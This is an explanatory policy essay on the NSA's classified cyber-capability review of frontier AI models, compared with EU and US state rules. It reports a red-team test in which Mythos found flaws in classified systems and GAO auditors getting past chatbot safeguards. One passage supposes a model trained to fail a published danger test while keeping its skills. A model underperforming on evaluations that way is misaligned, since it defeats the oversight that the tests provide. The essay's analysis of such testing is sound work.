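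Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, commissioned this review. When he released it, he accused Obama's officials of manipulating intelligence but did not mention that the reviewers had called the overall assessment defensible, The Japan Times reported. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history. The Senate Intelligence Committee, under Republican leadership, had examined the same split in 2020 and found it an honest difference between analysts. However, the reviewers also quote evidence that does not depend on later opinions of the assessment. In a message from the time, the NSA's director, Mike Rogers, told the CIA that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with how long they had been given.

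### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies have also disagreed about whether the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic first infected a person through an animal or a laboratory accident. According to a declassified report from the Director of National Intelligence's office in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought an animal more likely, with low confidence. The FBI, with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department, with low confidence, favoured a laboratory accident, though for different reasons. The CIA and one other agency could not decide. All of them agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

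In January 2025 the CIA shifted to the view, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from a laboratory than from nature, but said it still considered both explanations plausible. Officials told reporters that the shift did not come from new intelligence. This is unsurprising for a low-confidence judgement, which can change when analysts reweigh the same evidence.

Counting agencies does not settle the question either. In 2023, five agencies favored an animal origin and two favored a laboratory origin, but the FBI, one of those two, had the highest confidence. Much of the evidence that could decide between the two explanations is probably in China, if it still exists. By contrast, when American agencies disagree about an AI model, they can usually run another test, at least on what the model can do.

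### What the public learned about the Mythos tests

The public heard about one set of such tests second-hand in 2026. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he heard this from General Rudd, the NSA director. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

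Twelve days later an American official told the news agency AP that the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together with Anthropic. The model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, and exploiting it means using it to get in. Many flaws are hard to exploit because another defence stands in the way.

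Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, explained that the test was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weak points. By then, social media users had turned Senator Warner's remark into a confirmed breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he added that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

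The AP account is more careful than Warner's, but it relies on a single unnamed official, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official did not say how many systems had flaws, how serious the flaws were, or whether Mythos later exploited any of them. The access the model had at the start is not public either. That matters a great deal, because classified networks are normally separate from the internet and an outside attacker would first need a way in. Without knowing how long a skilled human team would have taken, an analyst cannot tell from "within hours" how much danger the model adds.

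More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration in a letter to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them had commercial reasons to want the models back, but they also used rival models for security work, so they could compare them.

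### When is a small probability enough?

Suppose everyone accepts the same assessment. Officials may still disagree about what to do, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that an unrestricted model leads to a serious attack, and L the loss if it does. Restricting the model costs C whether or not an attack would have happened, and prevents a share e of the loss. On average the restriction saves p × e × L, so it pays when that exceeds C, or in other words when

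p > C / (eL)

These figures are invented and could stand for billions of dollars. If L is 50 and e is 0.4, a restriction prevents a loss of 20 whenever an attack would otherwise have happened. A security agency might put C at 0.2, because it counts little beyond its own staff time and project delays. A civilian regulator might put C at 4, because it also counts customers who lose a service, defenders who lose a tool and companies that can no longer plan. The agency should then act when p is above 1% (0.2 divided by 20), and the regulator when p is above 20% (4 divided by 20).

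If analysts judge an attack "very unlikely", which in Directive 203 means 5–20%, the range lies between the agency's threshold of 1% and the regulator's of 20%. At 10%, for example, the restriction saves 2 on average, which is a net gain of 1.8 for the agency and a net loss of 2 for the regulator. Neither has misread the evidence, and better intelligence would settle the argument only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 20%.

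The share e falls if attackers can use a rival model instead. Lower values raise both thresholds:

| Share of the loss prevented (e) | Agency acts above | Regulator acts above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 20% | Never |

If e were 0.02, even the agency would not act on a "very unlikely" attack, so the two would agree. If the experts' letter is right about rival models, e may be small. A restriction could still be useful if rivals are some months behind, because defenders could use that time to repair the flaws the model can find. Testing other models is a direct way to estimate e and requires no secret informants.

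The regulator counts 20 times the cost that the agency does, so its threshold is 20 times as high whenever they use the same e and L, as in the first two rows. A larger L lowers both thresholds. If secret evidence showed that an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 rather than 50, then with e at 0.4 the regulator would act above 1%. The best argument for giving intelligence agencies a strong voice is that they may have such evidence, since they may know what an adversary has prepared to attack. They are less well placed to estimate C, most of which falls on companies and their customers. Directive 203 also tells analysts to stay out of policy, so the choice of a threshold belongs to whoever makes the decision, which under the June order is the NSA director. Allied governments may count the same costs and losses differently.

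Confidence affects the calculation when officials can wait for more evidence. Suppose p is 10% with low confidence, and a month of further tests would move it to 2% (three chances in four) or to 34% (one chance in four). The regulator would not restrict the model at 10% but would at 34%, for a net gain of 2.8. A one-in-four chance of that gain makes the tests worth 0.7 to the regulator. The agency would restrict the model at either 2% or 34%, so it has no reason to wait for tests that could not change its decision. It might offer to restrict the model first and test it afterwards, which would be a small loss by its own estimate but a large one by the regulator's.

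## How does the NSA decide that an AI model is dangerous?

Government testers put a model through a classified hacking test, and the NSA director compares the result with a classified threshold. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which is public, sets out this procedure in about a page. The White House has not published the framework, an unclassified document that tells companies how the review works.

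### What the order requires

Trump told the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the CISA director) to build the system within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the NIST director).

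The officials' first job under the White House order was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The officials also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Because the officials must "maintain" the process, they can raise or lower the threshold as models improve, and a company without clearances might never learn of the change.

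The NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other officials from the Department of War. The Commerce Secretary and NIST help design the test, but they are not on this second list, so they have no guaranteed say in applying it.

The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to the threshold, so the director might only have the power to set its level. Most commentators think it also covers verdicts on individual models, and the order gives that job to nobody else. On that reading, the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. He must consult the others but does not need their agreement. The order sets no deadline for his decision and does not require him to give reasons.

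The officials' second job was to design a voluntary framework with developers, who would be able to do three things:

- **Ask for a ruling:** a developer can find out whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
- **Give early access:** the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners".
- **Choose the partners:** the developer and the government together select the organisations that get the model early, so that these can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

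The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. During those 30 days, the government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against dishonest insiders. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that gathering sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers.

Section 3 of the order ends by saying that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, but section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to stop access to two Anthropic models. A company can stay out of the framework without breaking any rule, but the government has not promised to leave its models alone.

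### What changed after the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May in front of technology executives. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the plan collapsed hours beforehand, after a top adviser and some of the executives objected. The lobbying firm BGR, which compared the two versions, cited reports that the adviser was David Sacks, the president's former "AI czar".

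The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order allows 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. In the other notable change, officials now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of going straight to its director, as the draft had allowed. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vice President Vance's lawyer, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" because so much of the draft had survived. But the testers lose 60 days, which limits how often they can repeat a long and complicated attack.

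### The framework of August 2026

The officials met their deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

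Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps its parameters private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Semafor cited a Politico report that the review would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones.

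Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises press reports that the government would keep the model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, log everyone who used it, and restrict access even for the developer's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so the NSA director may rule on a model's hacking ability while others assess other risks.

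At least one company has used the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or say that a review took place. The government released 132 pages of records after Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out.

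The framework's largest known gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. A review before release would be more useful for these than for closed models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the files back. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the use of Chinese models as a separate fight. Officials had considered other measures, including a trade blacklist, an official warning against using the models, and a rule making American companies that host them liable for breaches. On the day of the August meeting, officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).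 Unless they do, hackers who lose access to a closed American model may be able to download a substitute.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Protect Democracy argued. So the usual reasons for secrecy do not explain why a company outside the August meeting cannot read the rules for taking part. One White House official told Axios that just because papers were unclassified, the government did not have to "broadcast them to everyone". That shows the White House may withhold the text but gives no reason for doing so. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might not take part because they knew too little. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to Gold's (2026) *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. They argued that secrecy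 would favour the largest laboratories, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks.

A column in Semafor offered the innocent explanation that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The writer argued that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's real use is to show the government what is coming. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm.

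### Has the administration secretly rejected models?

Axios co-founder VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026) that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models". He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, occasionally slows them, and in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

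The evidence for the rejections is thin. VandeHei cites no source for the claim, not even an unnamed official, and gives no model, company or date. He writes only that he had picked up insights during a week in Washington and San Francisco. He also doesn't explain "rejected", which could mean a formal refusal, a request to wait, or advice that led a company to change its plans. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated the report but noted that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified it.

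Other parts of the article have more support. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei evidently had well-placed sources, so his claim about rejected models is plausible, but it still rests on one sentence for which he gave no source.

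VandeHei's "several models" may also include cases that the public already knew about. In June the administration stopped access to two Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited its next release to partners approved by the government. He says "the administration" rejected the models, so readers cannot conclude that the NSA director did it under section 3. A formal veto would also be hard to reconcile with the clause against licensing, but a request would not be. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption, though he could not establish whether all of them did.

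### The case for a secret test

Public tests become less reliable over time. Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them in training. Its score then rises without a matching gain in skill, which researchers call overfitting.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry problems, with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Scale says it is holding back the questions because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests of their own for the same reason. Overfitting is a real problem, though Scale has a commercial interest in governments worrying about it.

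A developer might also want a low score on a test for danger, because that would avoid the designation. If the NSA published its tasks, a company could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Publishing the tasks could also help America's enemies by showing them which attacks the government can detect. A realistic test might include flaws that software makers have not yet fixed, which any reader could exploit. If the NSA based the hardest tasks on its own operations, foreign governments would learn how the agency breaks into their networks.

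### The case against

A secret test can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. Even a public test can contain serious errors, as OpenAI found when it audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In each of the benchmark's 500 problems, a model must repair a real software fault, and automatic checks test whether the repair works. OpenAI had paid software developers to weed out bad problems before it released the set in 2024. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 82 of these (59.4%), the checks were faulty and rejected correct repairs, so even a perfect programmer could have lost about 16 points out of 100.

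The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which supports keeping tests secret. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, but faulty checks make it look less capable. If the NSA's test had faulty checks, a dangerous model could pass as harmless.

OpenAI found the faulty checks because it could read the problems and its models' attempts to solve them, and because it had reason to wonder why those models kept failing. A developer whose model the NSA designates has just as much reason to look for errors but may not be allowed to see the tasks. Other parts of government could look instead, but the Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

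The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and experience of AI and cybersecurity, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency. They could still find mistakes in the NSA's assessments, because that depends more on expertise and access than on independence from the agency.

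The dispute is partly about how much to keep secret. Scale withheld DualChem's questions but published their number and subject, who wrote and reviewed them, and how well the models did. It tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, under which the government has published thresholds such as encryption key length while classifying its assessment methods. She suggests a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review.

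The arguments for secrecy are strong for the test tasks but much weaker for details such as how many times the testers run each task or whether they first switch off the model's safeguards. An enemy would learn little from those details, and outsiders need them to know what a score means.

### How much can ten attempts prove?

A model may succeed at an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, so its score depends partly on luck. The UK AI Security Institute, which publishes some of its results, has tested whether models can take over a simulated company network from start to finish. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10.

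The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed over thousands. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The first two rows below show the institute's results, and the other two show what the intervals would be if the success rates were the same over 100 attempts.

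| Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 in 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

The first two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so the results are not enough to establish that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The same success rates over 100 attempts each would leave almost no doubt that the later version was better.

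Testers can work out in advance how many attempts they need. For a margin of error m, the number is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the true success rate and 1.96 is the figure that corresponds to 95%. The number is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points it comes to 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96, hence the rule of thumb of 100 runs. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many. A long attack can take many hours and a great deal of computing, so testers with 30 days and several kinds of attack to try may have to settle for a wide margin.

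If the NSA's threshold were a 50% success rate (a figure invented for this example), a model exactly at the threshold would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. The director might then wrongly clear it. Even if a model failed all ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend up to 31%.

The average may also be the wrong measure, because a hacker who can try again needs only one success. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97%, and even at 7% it is about 52%. Real defenders might notice the early failures and block the rest. The British institute warned that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the score cannot show how much difference they would make. A sensible threshold would specify how often a model must succeed, how many attempts it gets and how much they may cost.

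Small samples are a problem for other government testers too. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours each and obtained information that could help an attacker. Anthropic objected that the office had run too few trials for statistical significance. The auditors agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The small number of trials is publicly known because the office published its report, though it withheld the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards.

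### Who would use the model?

A model's danger depends partly on who would use it, which even a perfect test of its abilities doesn't measure. Two models might each take over the test network in 60 of 100 attempts. One runs only on its developer's computers, where staff check customers' identities and can cut off anyone who misuses it. The other is much more dangerous because a foreign intelligence service has stolen it.

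The order bases the designation on a model's hacking ability alone, even if the NSA knows from its own intelligence that a hostile service has broken into a laboratory. The unpublished framework reportedly adds "national security risks", which may let officials consider who might use the model, but nobody outside the process can tell how.

Section 3 deals with users directly only when the developer and the government choose trusted partners, and it gives no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified without learning anything about the test.

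## What do civilian regulators and companies need from a rule?

A company wants to know what the government will require of a new model before it spends money training it. A civilian regulator wants rules that its staff can apply the same way to every company and that will survive a challenge in court.

### What makes a rule usable

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, drew up the best-known list of criteria in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he thought rules should be general, public, prospective (applying only to what people do after the rule appears), coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and that officials should follow them. People cannot obey a rule they cannot read or one that officials write after the event.

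A secret rule can still instruct officials, which is one function of law. NSA staff may know exactly which models exceed the classified threshold, but a developer cannot use that threshold to decide what to build.

The right to appeal belongs to a set of procedural principles separate from Fuller's eight criteria. These principles also include a hearing before an independent tribunal, a lawyer, a chance to challenge the evidence and a decision with reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguing a case is difficult if the law is secret or keeps changing. A right to appeal against an NSA designation would therefore be of little use to a company that could not see the threshold.

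The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1944 that governments should follow "rules fixed and announced before-hand" so that people could plan their affairs. His critics reply that no modern government can do without discretion. Fuller also accepted that some government tasks call for "managerial direction" rather than general rules. Protecting military networks from a new hacking tool is probably such a task. Stopping a company's sales is harder to justify as one, because it affects people outside the government who have made their own plans.

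### When does a precise rule beat case-by-case judgement?

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to settle the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because each driver has to guess what a court would say, and each court has to decide the question again. Rules therefore tend to be better for things that happen often.

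A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let F be the extra cost of working out a rule in advance, n the number of times a year that somebody needs to know what the law requires, T the number of years before the rule goes out of date, and s the saving each time from looking up a rule instead of paying for advice or a lawsuit. The rule is cheaper when

n × T × s > F

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $20 million to work out, lasts two years and saves $50,000 each time it replaces a separate judgment. If developers release ten frontier models a year, the rule saves only $1 million, so judging each model separately would be cheaper. If 1,000 businesses a year also need to know whether they can rely on those models, the rule saves another $100 million. It breaks even at 200 cases a year.

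This is a good argument for letting experts judge the hacking ability of each new frontier model, since there are few of them and each differs from the last, but it does not justify secrecy. Drivers know that the law forbids excessive speed and can read past judgments to see what courts meant by it. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. A rule written in advance will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and a single missed one could cost far more than all the legal fees.

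### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under the Act, officials presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this class (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers can tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold because they have to reserve computing power well before training, according to Commission guidance quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

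A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It can then use test results or other evidence to argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission must give reasons if it disagrees, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Six months after a designation, the developer can request a reassessment.

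Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and that the developer can challenge that decision too. In Kaplow's terms, the EU uses a rule for ordinary cases and a standard for exceptions.

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training material. Most must also keep technical documents and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, though some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from parts of these duties. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. These extra duties also apply to openly licensed models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار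 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), whereas the White House framework reportedly covers only closed models.

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to show companies how to meet these duties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A signatory still has to obey the Act, but the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

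The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

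Under the guidance, a business that adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If it cannot find out how much computing power went into a systemic-risk model, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the threshold. A bank that uses 10²¹ operations to teach a large model about mortgages can tell without legal advice that it is well below the threshold.

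A good rule also needs enough officials to apply it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, which is few for a law that covers every general-purpose model sold in Europe.

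The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some developers had to answer questions about safety, security and outside testing. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material had to explain how they were complying. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

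### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties but none of these states' duties for frontier models.

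California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. No official has to approve a model, so the developer chooses the release date.

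New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and requires them to publish their safety plans. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026, according to an October report by WXXI News. Latham & Watkins wrote in June 2026 that Illinois legislators had just passed their own bill, SB 315.

Latham & Watkins suggested that companies use these published thresholds as a rough guide to the NSA's secret one, and thought the federal definition was unlikely to be much broader. That is a reasonable guess about how many models the NSA will designate, but a poor way to predict which ones, because the NSA tests for hacking ability. A small model trained mainly to find software flaws could qualify even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

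### What companies plan around

A company that expects a 30-day government review can do its own final tests at the same time, so the review may delay release only a little. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to allow for the 30 days, arrange security clearances early and prepare to protect trade secrets during the review. Customers should also expect delays.

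The deemed-export rules apply to a developer's foreign staff, except permanent residents. Advance notice of a new control gives managers time to apply for licences or move people to other projects. If a control takes effect overnight, managers may have to shut researchers out of a model they built.

**Customer contracts.** A hospital that builds a service on a model needs to know who pays if the model becomes unavailable. Lawyers can write a clause for a known date or a known kind of review, with a notice period and a substitute model. If neither side can describe the event in advance, the contract has to rely on general wording about government action, and the parties may later disagree about what it covers.

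**Insurance.** Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually pays only after physical damage to property. A developer that lost sales because officials stopped a model would probably get nothing unless it had bought special cover. Insurers base prices on past losses, and there are hardly any of this kind. Published duties at least give insurers something to check before offering a policy.

### Is the 30-day review voluntary for a government contractor?

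Participation is legally voluntary, and the June order sets no penalty for staying out. But Levi and colleagues warned that companies that refuse might find it harder to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity or become trusted partners. Losing those advantages may matter little to a company that sells only to consumers. A defence contractor has more to lose, especially since agencies are to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy in NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI.

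Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, summed up the risk as "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". When most of an industry follows a voluntary scheme, courts and customers may begin to treat it as the normal standard of care. After an attack, a plaintiff could ask why the developer skipped a review that its competitors had accepted. Ropes & Gray also warned that foreign governments may object if their developers hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

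Both firms made these predictions in June, before the framework existed, and neither named a company that had lost a contract by refusing. Law firms also gain business when clients worry. The NSA's use of Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to shut Anthropic out suggests that a supplier with a good enough model can keep some government business despite official opposition. But a contractor whose product the government could easily replace would be wise to treat the review as a condition of doing business.

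### How stable are civilian rules?

Civilian rules also change, sometimes at the last moment. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Its rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

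| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards companies needed were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission first wanted the duties to begin once standards were available, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

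The delay hurt companies that had prepared for August 2026 because they spent money earlier than they had to, though it did not cause any of them to break the law. It also rewards companies that release early, because a system that goes on sale before the new start date escapes the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay did not affect developers of general-purpose models. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies had about four months' notice before the ban started, on schedule, on 2 December 2026. The Commission was still taking comments on its draft guidance until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so companies had to obey the ban for at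 least five weeks without final guidance on what it covered.

Improvements in training methods and chips also make thresholds based on computing power go out of date. If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 could be matched with 5 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more companies train models that are above the threshold but no longer exceptional.

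Lawmakers expected this. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when advances in training methods or hardware require it, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. The Commission has already raised the figure in its guidance on what counts as a general-purpose model, from the 10²² operations suggested in a working paper to 10²³ in the final version of 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Companies learned of the increase about two weeks before the duties began, though it worked in their favour.

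American federal policy has been the least stable. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Trump repealed Biden's AI order, set out to remove regulation, and then put the NSA in charge of designating dangerous models. State laws are also under pressure from the administration's task force and, according to Ropes & Gray, from its March 2026 request that Congress set a single national standard. Civilian control did not protect Biden's policy, because that policy depended on an order that the next president could cancel. A statute is harder to undo. The EU, for example, took eight months to change the dates in its own, even on a fast track.

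Companies can still plan for much of this. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the Biden order, and the election date was known. While the EU debated its delay, a company could prepare for the earlier deadline and meet either one. An outdated threshold changes through a public procedure, for reasons developers can follow in their own training data. In each case, a company can list the likely outcomes and estimate what each would cost.

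It cannot do that if officials may lower a classified threshold without announcing it, or stop one company's model immediately, as happened to Anthropic in June. Acting without notice can be justified, because a warning would give hostile users time to exploit the model before they lost access to it. But keeping the reasons secret also affects companies the order does not name. When a regulator publishes its decision against one developer, other developers can read it and fix the same fault in their own models. If the reasons are classified, they cannot tell whether their models have that fault or whether they will be next.

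## What happened when the US restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

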